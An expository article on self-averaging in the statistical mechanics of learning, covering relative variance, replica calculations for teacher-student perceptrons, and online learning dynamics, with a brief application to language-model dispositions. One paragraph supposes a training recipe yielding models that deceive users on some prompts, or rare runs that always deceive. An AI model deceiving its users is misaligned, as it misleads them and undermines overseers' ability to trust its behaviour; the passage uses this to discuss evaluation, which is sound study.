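# Self-averaging in the statistical mechanics of learning, and whether learned behavior shares it

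## What self-averaging means and what varies between training runs

Self-averaging is a concept from statistical physics, which derives the behavior of large objects from the behavior of their many small parts. A quantity is self-averaging if it has nearly the same value in almost every large random system of a given kind, so a single system can represent the whole collection. Physicists developed the idea for disordered materials such as alloys, and in the 1980s they began to apply the same methods to neural networks. For a network, the question is which properties would come out the same if a developer trained it again by the same recipe but with a fresh sample of data and fresh random starting weights (the adjustable numbers that training tunes).

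In many simplified models, theory predicts that the second network would make errors on new examples about as often as the first. It is much less clear whether the two networks would also have similar inclinations, such as refusing dangerous requests or deceiving their users.

### Disorder and relative variance

In some alloys, magnetic atoms sit at random places in a nonmagnetic metal. Each atom carries a small magnetic moment, called a spin, which can flip. The atoms' positions are fixed, and they determine which spins tend to align and which tend to oppose each other. Physicists call this frozen randomness quenched disorder, or just disorder. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, explains that the disorder changes far more slowly than the spins, so each new specimen is a new experiment with its own fixed, random arrangement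 of atoms.

In principle, then, every property of the alloy depends on the draw. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, remark that this would be a disaster if it held for large specimens, because physicists want a theory of the material and not of one particular lump. Whether it holds is a matter of how much a property varies from lump to lump. Let X be the property, N the size of the system, and let square brackets stand for the average over all draws of the disorder. The relative variance is

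R_X = Var(X) / [X]² = ([X²] − [X]²) / [X]².

The square root of R_X is the typical deviation as a fraction of the mean, so R_X = 0.01 means specimens typically differ from the mean by about 10%. X is self-averaging if R_X goes to zero as N grows.

Self-averaging is strong if R_X falls as 1/N, so that a system 100 times larger has deviations ten times smaller. It is weak if R_X falls as a smaller power of N. If R_X falls as 1/√N, for example, the same increase in size shrinks the deviations only about threefold. If R_X settles at a constant, there is no self-averaging, and a large system represents the collection no better than a small one. Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, found all three cases in simulated magnets with random bonds. Energy and magnetization were both strongly self-averaging at most temperatures, but at the temperature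 where magnetic order sets in, the energy was only weakly self-averaging and the magnetization was not self-averaging at all.

They also point out that when R_X falls with size, a few large specimens are enough to estimate the mean accurately. If R_X stays constant, the same accuracy requires as many large specimens as small ones, and each large one takes more work.

The simplest failure of self-averaging is a quantity with two separate favored values. Suppose X is 0 in half of all specimens and 1 in the other half. Then at any size the mean is 1/2, the variance is 1/4 and R_X is 1, and no specimen has the mean value. Self-averaging is a property of a quantity, not of a whole system. *Spin Glasses* explains that in some models of spin glasses (alloys of the kind just described), the energy is self-averaging but the overlap, a measure of how similar two configurations are, is not.

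Many authors define the property through probabilities instead. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), for example, requires X to lie within some margin ε of its average with probability 1 − ε, where ε shrinks to zero as N grows. If the relative variance vanishes, X concentrates around its mean in this sense. The converse can fail, because a very rare specimen with an enormous value may keep the variance large even when nearly all the others have similar values.

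### Sums and products

The usual argument for why large systems agree, which Wiseman and Domany trace to the physicist Robert Brout, starts by dividing the system into blocks much larger than the distance over which one part of the material influences another. The blocks are then almost independent. Neighboring blocks do interact at their surfaces, but the surfaces make up a vanishing share of a large volume. The energy per atom of the whole system is therefore the average of many almost independent block values. By the central limit theorem, this average has a bell-shaped distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of blocks. If single blocks have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the average over 100 blocks has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average over 10,000 blocks has a standard deviation of 0.002.

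This argument assumes that the blocks are independent. If any two blocks instead had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because some common cause pushed them all the same way, the standard deviation of the average would level off near 0.06, however many blocks there were. Aubin notes that the block argument does not cover systems with long-range interactions, for which mathematicians have had to find separate proofs. It may therefore not apply to neural networks, where almost any weight can affect almost any other.

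Products behave differently from sums. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, gives an example in which a number starts at 1 and doubles each time a fair coin lands heads. After n tosses, the number is Y = 2^X, where X is the number of heads. Typically about half the tosses are heads, so a typical Y is about 2^(n/2). But each toss multiplies the mean of Y by 3/2, the average of 1 and 2, so the mean is (3/2)^n, which grows faster.

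| Tosses n | Typical product | Mean product | R of the product | R of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 58 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3,325 | 7.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^17 | about 38,000 | 0.01 |

The base-2 logarithm of Y is X, a sum of independent tosses. Its relative variance is 1/n, so it is strongly self-averaging. The relative variance of Y itself is (10/9)^n − 1, which grows without limit. At 100 tosses, a few very lucky sequences raise the mean to about 360 times the typical value, and about 96% of sequences end below the mean. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page, notes that a simulation with few trials will mostly miss such rare events, so its average fluctuates greatly until the number of trials is large.

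This is why physicists average the free energy and avoid averaging the partition function. A configuration C is a complete arrangement of the parts, such as every spin up or down, and it has an energy E(C). At temperature T, the system is in C with probability e^(−E(C)/T) / Z. The partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E(C)/T) over all configurations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The free energy, F = −T ln Z, is useful because differentiating ln Z gives the average energy and its fluctuations, as Martin, Monasson and Zecchina show in *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*.

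If the system is again split into independent blocks, Z is the product of the blocks' partition functions and F is the sum of their free energies, so Z behaves like Y in the table and F like its logarithm. Physicists therefore average F over the disorder, which they call the quenched average. Averaging Z first and then taking the logarithm (the annealed average) is much easier, but it gives only a bound, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm. In the coin example, the logarithm of the average is 0.585 per toss and the average of the logarithm is 0.5, however many tosses there are. Castellani and Cavagna say the annealed average may be correct at high temperatures, where the disorder hardly matters, but it is normally wrong at low temperatures.

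### From materials to training runs

In learning, the network's weights take the place of the configuration, the training loss (the error on the training examples) takes the place of the energy, and the training set is the disorder. In the setup of Bordelon and colleagues, one draws a training set, finds the weights that minimize the loss on it, and measures the generalization error, the average error on new examples from the same source. Repeating this for many training sets gives a distribution of errors. The theory concerns what happens to that distribution in the thermodynamic limit, where network size and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio.

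*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise averages the free energy over datasets to obtain results that do not depend on a particular one. According to *Neural Networks*, an account of the statistical mechanics of learning, this average is not really necessary because each training set will typically lead to the same outcome. The result describes the vast majority of training sets but may not hold for the worst one.

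Bordelon and colleagues list self-averaging among the conditions for using their method, which calculates an average. If someone hoped to extend this to a new quantity, such as refusal rate, knowing the average over all networks that a recipe could produce would not by itself show how far a single network differs from that average.

Real training also has sources of randomness besides the training set. A run is one training of a network from start to finish. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same random choices.

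| Source | What differs | Does a seed fix it? | Does it still vary after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sample | Which examples the training set contains | Only if software draws them from a fixed pool | No |
| Initialization | The random starting weights | Yes | No |
| Data order | The sequence of examples, and any random alterations to them | Yes | No |
| Hardware noise | Tiny differences in the results of parallel arithmetic | No | The weights keep its effect on training; new noise can arise in use |
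| Answer sampling | The random choice among possible answers | Often | Yes |

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, divide the sources of variation between training runs into algorithmic sources, which designers add deliberately, and implementation sources, which come from hardware and software. Researchers can isolate most of them by holding the others fixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) did so for image classification networks, fixing two seeds and varying the third. After a single pass through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points between runs when everything varied, and any one source alone produced 60 to 75% of the full variance. Those shares add up to far more than 100%, so the sources' contributions are not additive. Apparently, one small disturbance of any kind is enough to change the course of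 training.

Even tiny disturbances from hardware noise can make training runs diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation. It notes that users of the software library can switch this noise off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it with a random seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) held everything else constant and found that the weights of networks trained on graphics processors still diverged within 100 steps, while runs on ordinary processors were identical.

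Repeating training runs in this way takes a lot of compute for large language models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines the noise from seeds and from data order separately, as standard deviations over repeated runs, but then uses the variation among the last saved versions of a single run as a substitute that needs less compute.

Once training ends, the weights are fixed by one random draw of the data, initialization, data order and hardware noise, much as the alloy has one fixed arrangement of atoms. The answer to a given prompt still varies, like the alloy's flipping spins. Some of this variation comes from deliberate sampling and some from the servers. Willison (2025) relays an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab which found that hosted models give varying results mainly because the load, and with it the number of requests processed together, keeps changing.

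A precise measurement of one model can still be a poor estimate for the training recipe that produced it. Suppose a recipe yields models that refuse about 20% of some set of requests, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Sampling 400 answers from one model gives an uncertainty of 2 points, and sampling 40,000 reduces it to 0.2. The standard deviation between runs is still 5 points, and sampling more answers from one model can't reveal it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds the noise from the choice of test questions, which is more a property of the test than of the network.

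### Dispositions and how to count them

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a class of situations. Some dogs, for example, are disposed to bark at visitors. If a dog barks at 30 out of 100 visitors, its behavior rate is 30%. Its response profile is the full list of its probabilities of barking at each visitor, which may show that it barks at nearly every mail carrier and never at a child. Another dog from the same litter, with the same trainer, might also bark at 30% of visitors, but at quite different ones.

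For a language model, the visitors are prompts. A trained model shows the behavior on prompt i with probability p_i. Its response profile over a fixed set of m prompts is the list p_1, ..., p_m, and its behavior rate is the average of that list, (p_1 + ... + p_m)/m. Either may or may not be self-averaging as models get larger and are trained on more data, and a stable rate does not imply a stable profile.

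Relative variance, R, needs some care with rare behaviors because it depends on whether we measure the behavior or its absence. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. R is then 1 for the compliance rate, which looks like large variation, and about one in a million for the 99.9% refusal rate. Both figures are correct, but the first is the relevant one if compliance is the danger.

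A disposition is also more than a score on a questionnaire. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which takes its notion of disposition from psychology, warns that a model's self-reports may not match its behavior. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, based on questionnaires and behavioral tasks given to dozens of models. Tests on people have a known problem called acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. A similar habit in a model could produce the same personality score in every training run, and the score would then be self-averaging without measuring the trait it is named for.

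Self-averaging is easily confused with universality, which means that a quantity is the same across different kinds of system. Any large piece of iron loses its magnetism at 770°C, but cobalt loses its magnetism at 1,115°C, so this temperature is not universal. Martin and colleagues explain that the two metals do share certain exponents, which describe how magnetization changes near those temperatures. Similarly, one training recipe might produce a refusal rate of 12% in every run, while a recipe with a different architecture or dataset might produce 40% in every run. The refusal rate would then be self-averaging but not universal.

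A self-averaging disposition can still be a bad one. A training recipe could produce models that deceive their users on close to 5% of prompts in every run. This consistency would make the fault easier to study, because a developer who found it in one run could expect it in the next and could check whether changing the recipe removed it. If instead one run in twenty produced a model that always deceived, and the other nineteen produced models that never did, the average would still be 5%, but a developer who tested a single run would most likely find nothing.

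## Why generalization error hardly depends on which training set was drawn

The perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights, is simple enough that one can follow a training set's effect on it with pen and paper. It takes N numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck compare its place in the field to that of the hydrogen atom in physics.

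### A student and a teacher

Physicists usually study learning with a pair of networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is a perceptron with fixed weights T. Each of the P training inputs is drawn at random, for example as N independent entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and is labeled with the teacher's output. A learning rule uses these examples to set the weights J of the student, which is also a perceptron. The generalization error ε is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random input. The number of examples per weight, α = P/N, stays fixed as N grows.

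The error depends on the student's weights only through the overlap R = J·T / (|J||T|), which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

ε = arccos(R)/π.

A perceptron outputs +1 when the input lies within 90 degrees of its weight vector. Whether student and teacher agree therefore depends only on the input's projection onto the plane containing their two weight vectors. This projection is equally likely to point in any direction (exactly so for Gaussian inputs, and very nearly so for coin tosses when N is large and no small group of weights dominates). The two networks disagree only if the projection falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between the vectors. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the probability of disagreement is θ/π. For example, a student at right angles to the teacher is wrong half the time, and one 30 degrees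 away is wrong on one input in six.

A perceptron's generalization error depends on a single number, R, even if the perceptron has a million weights. The error therefore varies between training sets only if R does.

### Hebb's rule worked through

The oldest learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

J = (1/N) Σ y_μ ξ_μ,

where ξ_μ is the μ-th input and y_μ its label. To find R, split J into a part along the teacher's direction and a part at right angles to it.

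Let u_μ be the component of the μ-th input along the teacher's direction. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label y_μ is its sign, so the example adds |u_μ|/N to the first part. The mean of |u| is √(2/π), about 0.80, so by the law of large numbers the sum over P = αN examples approaches α√(2/π) as N grows.

At right angles to the teacher, the label carries no information about the input. The contributions point every which way, and J takes a random walk of P steps, each about 1/√N long. The squared length of such a walk approaches P/N = α. Dividing the first part by the total length gives

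R = √(2α/(2α + π)).

At α = 5, R is about 0.872 and the error is about 16.3%. *Neural Networks* derives the same curve in the form ε = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)).

The calculation did not use the specific examples in the training set. Both parts of J are built from many independent terms, so their deviations from these limits shrink as 1/√N. For Gaussian inputs at α = 5, these deviations give the generalization error a standard deviation of about 0.106/√N across training sets.

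| Inputs N | Examples P | Standard deviation of the error | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.11 points | 0.00004 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.011 points | 0.0000004 |

The relative variance falls as 1/N, so the error is strongly self-averaging.

Unlike the generalization error, individual weights vary considerably from one training set to another. If the teacher's weights all have the same size, each weight of the Hebb student has a relative variance of π/(2α). At α = 5 that is 0.31, a typical deviation of 56%, and it doesn't shrink as the network grows. A new training set changes the direction of the random walk but hardly changes its length, and the error depends only on the length. Two students with the same error rate may therefore be wrong about different inputs.

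### Picking a student at random from those that fit

Hebb's rule produces one student, which usually gets some of its training examples wrong. Much of the theory instead concerns the version space, the set of all students that get every example right. Gibbs learning picks one of these students at random.

More generally, let E(W) be the number of training examples that a student with weights W gets wrong. The Gibbs distribution gives this student a probability proportional to e^(−βE(W)), where β is the inverse temperature. At zero temperature only the version space is left, and the partition function Z is its volume. As *Neural Networks* explains, gradient descent with a suitable amount of random noise settles into a Gibbs distribution if it runs long enough. The theory can therefore leave out the details of training, but it doesn't predict how long training must run to reach this distribution.

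Why would a random pick have a predictable error? *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* groups the students by their overlap with the teacher, which leads to a simple count. Almost all weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the teacher, and the share with overlap R is roughly (1 − R²)^(N/2). A student with overlap R labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and it has to do so P times. The expected volume of surviving students with overlap R is therefore about

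exp{ N [ ½ ln(1 − R²) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π) ] }.

The first term favors small overlaps, because there are so many such students, and the second favors large ones, because a larger fraction of them fits the data. At α = 5 the bracket is largest where the error is 15.5%. It is only 0.046 lower where the error is 20%, but N multiplies this difference. Students with 20% error fill about a hundredth of the volume that students at the peak fill when N = 100, and about 10^−20 of it when N = 1,000, so nearly every student that fits the data has nearly the same error.

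However, this count is flawed because it uses the annealed average, and a few training sets with unusually large version spaces inflate that average. The quenched average gives an error of 11.8% at α = 5.

### The replica calculation

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The replica method starts from the identity

[ln Z] = lim (n→0) ([Z^n] − 1)/n,

where square brackets again stand for the average over training sets. It holds because Z^n = e^(n ln Z), which is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. A single coin toss, which multiplies a number by 1 or 2, shows how it works. The average of Y^n is (1 + 2^n)/2, and the right-hand side tends to ½ ln 2, which is indeed the average logarithm.

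For a whole number n, Z^n describes n students, or replicas, that all learn from the same training set. Because the examples are independent, the average of Z^n over training sets splits into P identical factors, one per example. Each factor is the probability that all n students agree with the teacher on one random input. By the central limit theorem, the sums that the students and teacher compute on this input are jointly Gaussian, and their correlations are the overlaps, so each factor depends on the weights only through the overlaps.

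The remaining expression is an integral of exp(N × G) over the overlaps, where G combines the volume of student groups with given overlaps and α times the logarithm of the agreement probability. The saddle-point step keeps only the overlaps that maximize G, because they dominate the integral for large N, much as one value of R dominated the simple count.

To finish the calculation, physicists usually assume replica symmetry, meaning that every student has the same overlap R with the teacher and every pair of students has the same overlap q. They then let n go to zero, although the derivation was valid only for whole numbers. This last step is the main reason mathematicians long distrusted the method. *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026), a teaching introduction, still calls it an approximation, though an important one.

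If the teacher comes from the same distribution that the students do, then q = R and a single number is left. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) gives the result in a compact form that covers a whole family of perceptrons. The average of (ln Z)/N is the maximum over r of

½ ln(1 − r) + r/2 − α ⟨H(ψ)⟩,

and the r at which the maximum occurs is the typical overlap. For the ordinary perceptron, ψ = Φ(t√(r/(1−r))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t is a standard Gaussian number and the angle brackets average over t. H(ψ) = −ψ ln ψ − (1−ψ) ln(1−ψ) measures how uncertain the label of a new example still is. Solving numerically for r gives the learning curve.

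| Examples per weight α | Error with Hebb's rule | Error with Gibbs learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 3.1% |

A student chosen at random from those that fit every training example does worse than the crude sum from Hebb's rule when there is little data, but much better when there is more. Its error falls as about 0.62/α, while the error of Hebb's rule falls only as 1/√(2πα). According to *Neural Networks*, the error falls as 0.57/α for the perceptron that separates the two classes with the widest margin, and as 0.44/α for the best possible classifier, which is not itself a perceptron.

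This calculation uses self-averaging twice, first at the start, when it substitutes the average of ln Z for its value on the student's one training set. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) state that ln Z is self-averaging in their model in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, and note that standard techniques prove it. At positive temperature, swapping one example for another changes any student's number of errors by at most 1, so it changes ln Z by at most β. A standard inequality then limits the variance of (ln Z)/N to αβ²/(4N), which vanishes as N grows. This argument relies on each example having little effect, where the argument for materials relied on independent blocks. The bound becomes useless at zero temperature, where one example can in principle eliminate most of the version space.

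The second assumption, replica symmetry, is the riskier of the two. If R and q could take several values for the same α, a self-averaging free energy would not be enough to make the error predictable.

### Typical cases and worst cases

The method grew out of work on memory. In 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated how the volume of suitable weights shrinks as a perceptron stores more random patterns, and found that it vanishes at two patterns per weight. Gardner and Bernard Derrida then introduced the random teacher. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung showed in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples when the weights vary continuously and the training error is smooth. When the weights are discrete, the error can drop suddenly to zero, a transition that Géza Györgyi also found in 1990. *Statistical mechanics of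 learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) set out the general framework of Gibbs distributions and replicas, which also covers rules that the student cannot reproduce exactly. Manfred Opper and Wolfgang Kinzel solved the case of linear perceptrons and wrote widely used reviews.

Computer scientists were meanwhile working on a different kind of guarantee, known as PAC or VC bounds. Such a bound holds for most training sets, but it allows for the worst possible teacher, the worst distribution of inputs and the worst student among those that fit the data. This makes the bound loose. For a perceptron that fits all its examples, a common textbook version limits the error to about (2/α) log₂(2eα) when N is large. At α = 20 this limit is 68%, above the 50% error of random guessing, while a typical Gibbs student has an error of 3.1%.

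*Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) also points out that a smooth upper bound does not imply that the error itself is smooth, so the bounds can hide sudden transitions. The paper says most machine-learning theorists nevertheless set the physicists' approach aside because it required strong assumptions about the data and the replica method had not been proved. Worst-case analysis is still needed when an adversary might choose the data, but the typical case is what matters for whether a second random training set would give the same result.

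### What mathematicians have proved

The objection about rigor is now much weaker. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula for models whose label is any reasonable function, possibly noisy, of a weighted sum of the inputs. This class includes the perceptron. They assume independent random inputs, a fixed α, and a student that knows both the labeling function and the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from.

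The quantity (ln Z)/N converges in probability to the replica-symmetric formula, so nearly every large training set gives about the same value. For almost every α, exactly one value of the overlap between the teacher and a randomly drawn student maximizes the formula, and the overlap converges to that value. The best achievable error then converges to an explicit function of that value.

The exceptional values of α are those where two overlaps tie. A perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has such a point at α ≈ 1.249. Below it, even the best student makes errors, and above it the error can be zero. Barbier and colleagues also studied a practical algorithm, approximate message passing, which repeatedly refines an estimate of each weight. This algorithm reaches zero error only above α ≈ 1.493. Between these two values, the examples determine the teacher almost completely, but the algorithm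 fails to find it. The algorithm's error is also the same for nearly every training set.

*Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier, 2019) treats the overlaps themselves in a more general setting that includes committee machines, networks with a few hidden neurons that vote on the output. The overlap is then a small table with one number for each pair of a teacher neuron and a student neuron. The proof adds a tiny amount of information about the teacher's weights, too little to change the free energy in the limit, and shows that every entry of the table then concentrates. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) extends this to overlaps among more than two students.

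Both proofs rely on the Nishimori identity, which follows directly from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone draws a teacher, uses it to label the examples, then draws students from the exact distribution of teachers compatible with those labels. Nobody who saw only the examples and the weight vectors could tell which vector was the teacher's, so teacher and student are interchangeable in any average. This is why q = R, and it also limits the fluctuations enough to rule out several competing overlaps. In spin glasses at low temperature, no such identity limits the fluctuations, and the overlap does not concentrate.

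The identity requires the student's assumptions to match how the data were generated. The quantum-perceptron paper's formula matches the proved one, but the paper still relies on the standard replica assumptions because the proof doesn't cover its combination of random binary inputs and a discontinuous labeling function.

### How large is large enough

All these results concern the limit of infinite N. Sollich's *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant* treats finite N, for a perceptron that outputs the weighted sum itself. In this model, generalization depends on the response function, an average of the inverse eigenvalues of a matrix built from the training inputs and a term that penalizes large weights. Adding one example changes the response function by an amount of order 1/N, of which only a part of order 1/N^(3/2) varies unpredictably with the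 example added. The unpredictable parts of all αN changes are almost independent, so their sum is of order 1/N. Even if they all had the same sign, it would be at most of order 1/√N.

The average itself also shifts slightly at finite size. Without the penalty on large weights, and for α above 1, the average response is 1/(α − 1 − 1/N), compared with 1/(α − 1) in the limit. At α = 2, the limit is off by about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. Sollich defined a critical size above which the limit is a good approximation to the average error, and found that it is below 5 whenever α is under 0.8 or over 1.72. Without the penalty, the bound on the critical size grows without limit near α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of weights.

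Engel and Van den Broeck trained an ordinary perceptron with 20 inputs to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. After a few hundred examples, out of about a million possible inputs, its error was already small. Its average error over 1,000 random training sets was close to the replica curve, which was derived for infinite N. This confirms the predicted mean, but a plot of means doesn't show how much the error varied from one training set to another.

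### Networks with hidden layers

In modern networks, the neurons in the layers between input and output can learn features suited to the task. Until recently, theorists could solve only simplified versions: networks with a few hidden neurons, networks so wide that their inner weights barely change in training, or networks with only linear neurons.

Nwemadji and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of K neurons, where K is large but much smaller than N, and the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, NK. Their theory needs three kinds of overlap (student with teacher, student with student, and student with itself). It predicts a transition at which hidden neurons stop performing much the same function and specialize, each aligning with one neuron of the teacher. To test the predictions, they trained networks by noisy gradient descent from a random starting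 point and from one close to the teacher. At each amount of data, the results from at least one starting point matched a solution of the theory. This supports the formulas, but it also means that the error of a real run may depend on its starting point.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with several hidden layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, trained on about as many examples as there are weights. As the data increase, specialization spreads from the first layers to the deeper ones. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) studies scaling laws, which describe how error falls with more data, in networks of this width. Barbier and colleagues' theory describes networks after optimal training and makes no claims about the training process.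 They also report that practical algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions, which the theory also predicts.

For these wider networks, the evidence that the error is self-averaging is weaker than for the perceptron. To compare its theory with experiments, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), which treats networks with a single hidden layer, has to assume that the error of a randomly drawn student concentrates. In one experiment, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues used networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons and drew ten combinations of training set and teacher. Ten draws at one size indicate the spread, but not how it shrinks as networks grow.

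### What real data do to the assumptions

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) stresses solvable limits with explicit ranges of validity. The result here holds under the assumptions of simple inputs, a fixed α and a known learning rule.

Real data are not made up of independent random values. Correlations between the components of an input do not by themselves prevent self-averaging. Sollich's argument still works for Gaussian inputs with correlated components, and only the predicted value changes. Dependence between examples is more serious, because it reduces the number of independent terms in the sums. Suppose a Hebb student with 10,000 inputs has 50,000 training examples, but these are 500 originals copied 100 times each. Its weights point in exactly the same direction as if it had seen only the originals. Counting only the originals gives α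 = 0.05 and the correct error of 44%, whereas counting every copy gives α = 5 and a mistaken prediction of 16%.

Keeping α fixed has some basis in practice. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues point out that the most compute-efficient way to train large language models is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. But the examples relevant to whatever one wants to predict must also grow in proportion to the parameters. If the training set contains on average five examples of some rare kind of input, the number varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 2.2, however large the rest of the training set is. Such inputs barely affect the overall error, but performance on them could differ a good deal from one training set to the next.

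The assumption about the learning rule is the hardest to satisfy. Developers do not draw their networks from a Gibbs distribution, and they stop training long before equilibrium. There is also usually no teacher with the same architecture as the student. When the student cannot reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, the choice of examples matters more, and *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* reports that spin-glass phases can appear, with many equally good solutions separated by high barriers.

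## How initialization and data order average out during training

The Gibbs distribution does not describe the path that training takes. To follow that path, physicists study online learning, in which the network is trained on each example only once and its weights change slightly each time. The data sample and the data order then form a single random sequence of examples, and the only other source of randomness is the initialization.

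### From random steps to a smooth curve

Take again a perceptron student with weights J and a teacher with weights T, this time of length 1. Under the perceptron learning rule, the student changes only when it gets an example wrong:

J_new = J + (η/N) · ½(y − s) · ξ.

Here ξ is the input, y the teacher's label, s the student's answer and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. The error depends only on r = J·T and q = J·J. The overlap is r/√q, so the error is again arccos(r/√q)/π.

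For Gaussian inputs, the average effect of the next example on r and q depends only on r and q themselves. If t is the number of examples seen divided by N, this gives a closed pair of equations for large N:

dr/dt = η(1 − r/√q)/√(2π)

dq/dt = 2η(r − √q)/√(2π) + η² arccos(r/√q)/π.

In the first equation, r grows until student and teacher point the same way. In the second, the η² term comes from the squared length of the updates. Each update adds about η²/N, but the number of updates in a run is proportional to N, so the term does not vanish as N grows.

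These equations use averages in place of actual values. To see why this works, suppose η = 1 and the student starts with length 1 at right angles to the teacher. One example changes r by 0.40/N on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58/N, so the random variation in a single step is larger than the average change. Over the first 0.1N examples, the average changes add up to about 0.04, whatever N is. The random variations are nearly independent and partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.18/√N, which is 0.006 for N = 1,000 and 0.0006 for N = 100,000.

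*Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same reasoning covers networks with a hidden layer. Because the current weights are independent of the next example, the central limit theorem makes the neurons' weighted sums Gaussian, with correlations determined by the overlaps. The number of equations depends on the number of hidden neurons, not the number of inputs. For each setting, the paper reports a single simulation with 784 inputs, whose error closely followed the predicted curve. If the error were not self-averaging, it would vary from run to run, and a single run would be a poor test of the predicted average.

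*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) uses equations for the deterministic path of training to compute the best schedule for learning rates or for the difficulty of examples. A schedule that is best for this path should be close to best for nearly every large run.

### What the proofs require

For years, only plausible arguments and simulations supported the deterministic equations. In *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, Reents and Urbanczik (1998) proved them for any rule that changes the weights by 1/N times some function of the weights and the latest example, provided the number of order parameters stays fixed as N grows.

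The proof requires three conditions. Near the predicted path, the order parameters' rate of change must vary smoothly with their values (it must be Lipschitz). As N grows, the starting values and the average updates must approach those in the equations. Finally, single updates must not be too large. If an example changes the order parameters Q by F/N, the mean square of F must stay below C²(|Q| + 1)² for some constant C, even in states that a run rarely visits.

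The mean squared distance between a run and the predicted path is then at most

4(1/N + l² + h²) · e^(4At),

where l and h are the errors in the starting values and in the average updates, and A is a constant. If l and h shrink at least as fast as 1/√N, the bound falls as 1/N at any fixed time t. But it also grows exponentially with t, and once t reaches about (ln N)/(4A) it guarantees nothing.

If the limit on single updates holds only near the predicted path, nearly every run still follows that path (convergence in probability), but the average over all runs may not. Reents and Urbanczik give the example of a random walk whose steps are proportional to Q − 1, where Q is its squared length. Starting from zero, almost every walk follows Q = t/(1 + t). But the first step has a minute chance of being so large that the walk then explodes, and these rare cases make the average of Q diverge as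 N grows.

Reents and Urbanczik's other counterexample breaks the smoothness condition. A student perceptron starts with all weights at zero, and half of its training inputs are a scaled copy of the teacher's weight vector. If that input comes first, the student points in exactly the teacher's direction after one step and never changes again, but if an ordinary input comes first, the student learns at the usual gradual pace. The first input splits the runs into two groups, however large N is. Reents and Urbanczik admit the example is contrived, but it shows how much can depend on fine details of the inputs.

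A more general theorem came from Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on one example or a small batch at a time. The theorem applies to any fixed number of summary statistics, such as overlaps, lengths or the loss, whose average changes depend only on one another when N is large. Their path u converges to a solution of

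du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB,

where h is the trend, B is a random walk in continuous time and Σ is the strength of the noise. In all the paper's examples Σ is zero for the most natural statistics, so the path is deterministic once its starting point is given.

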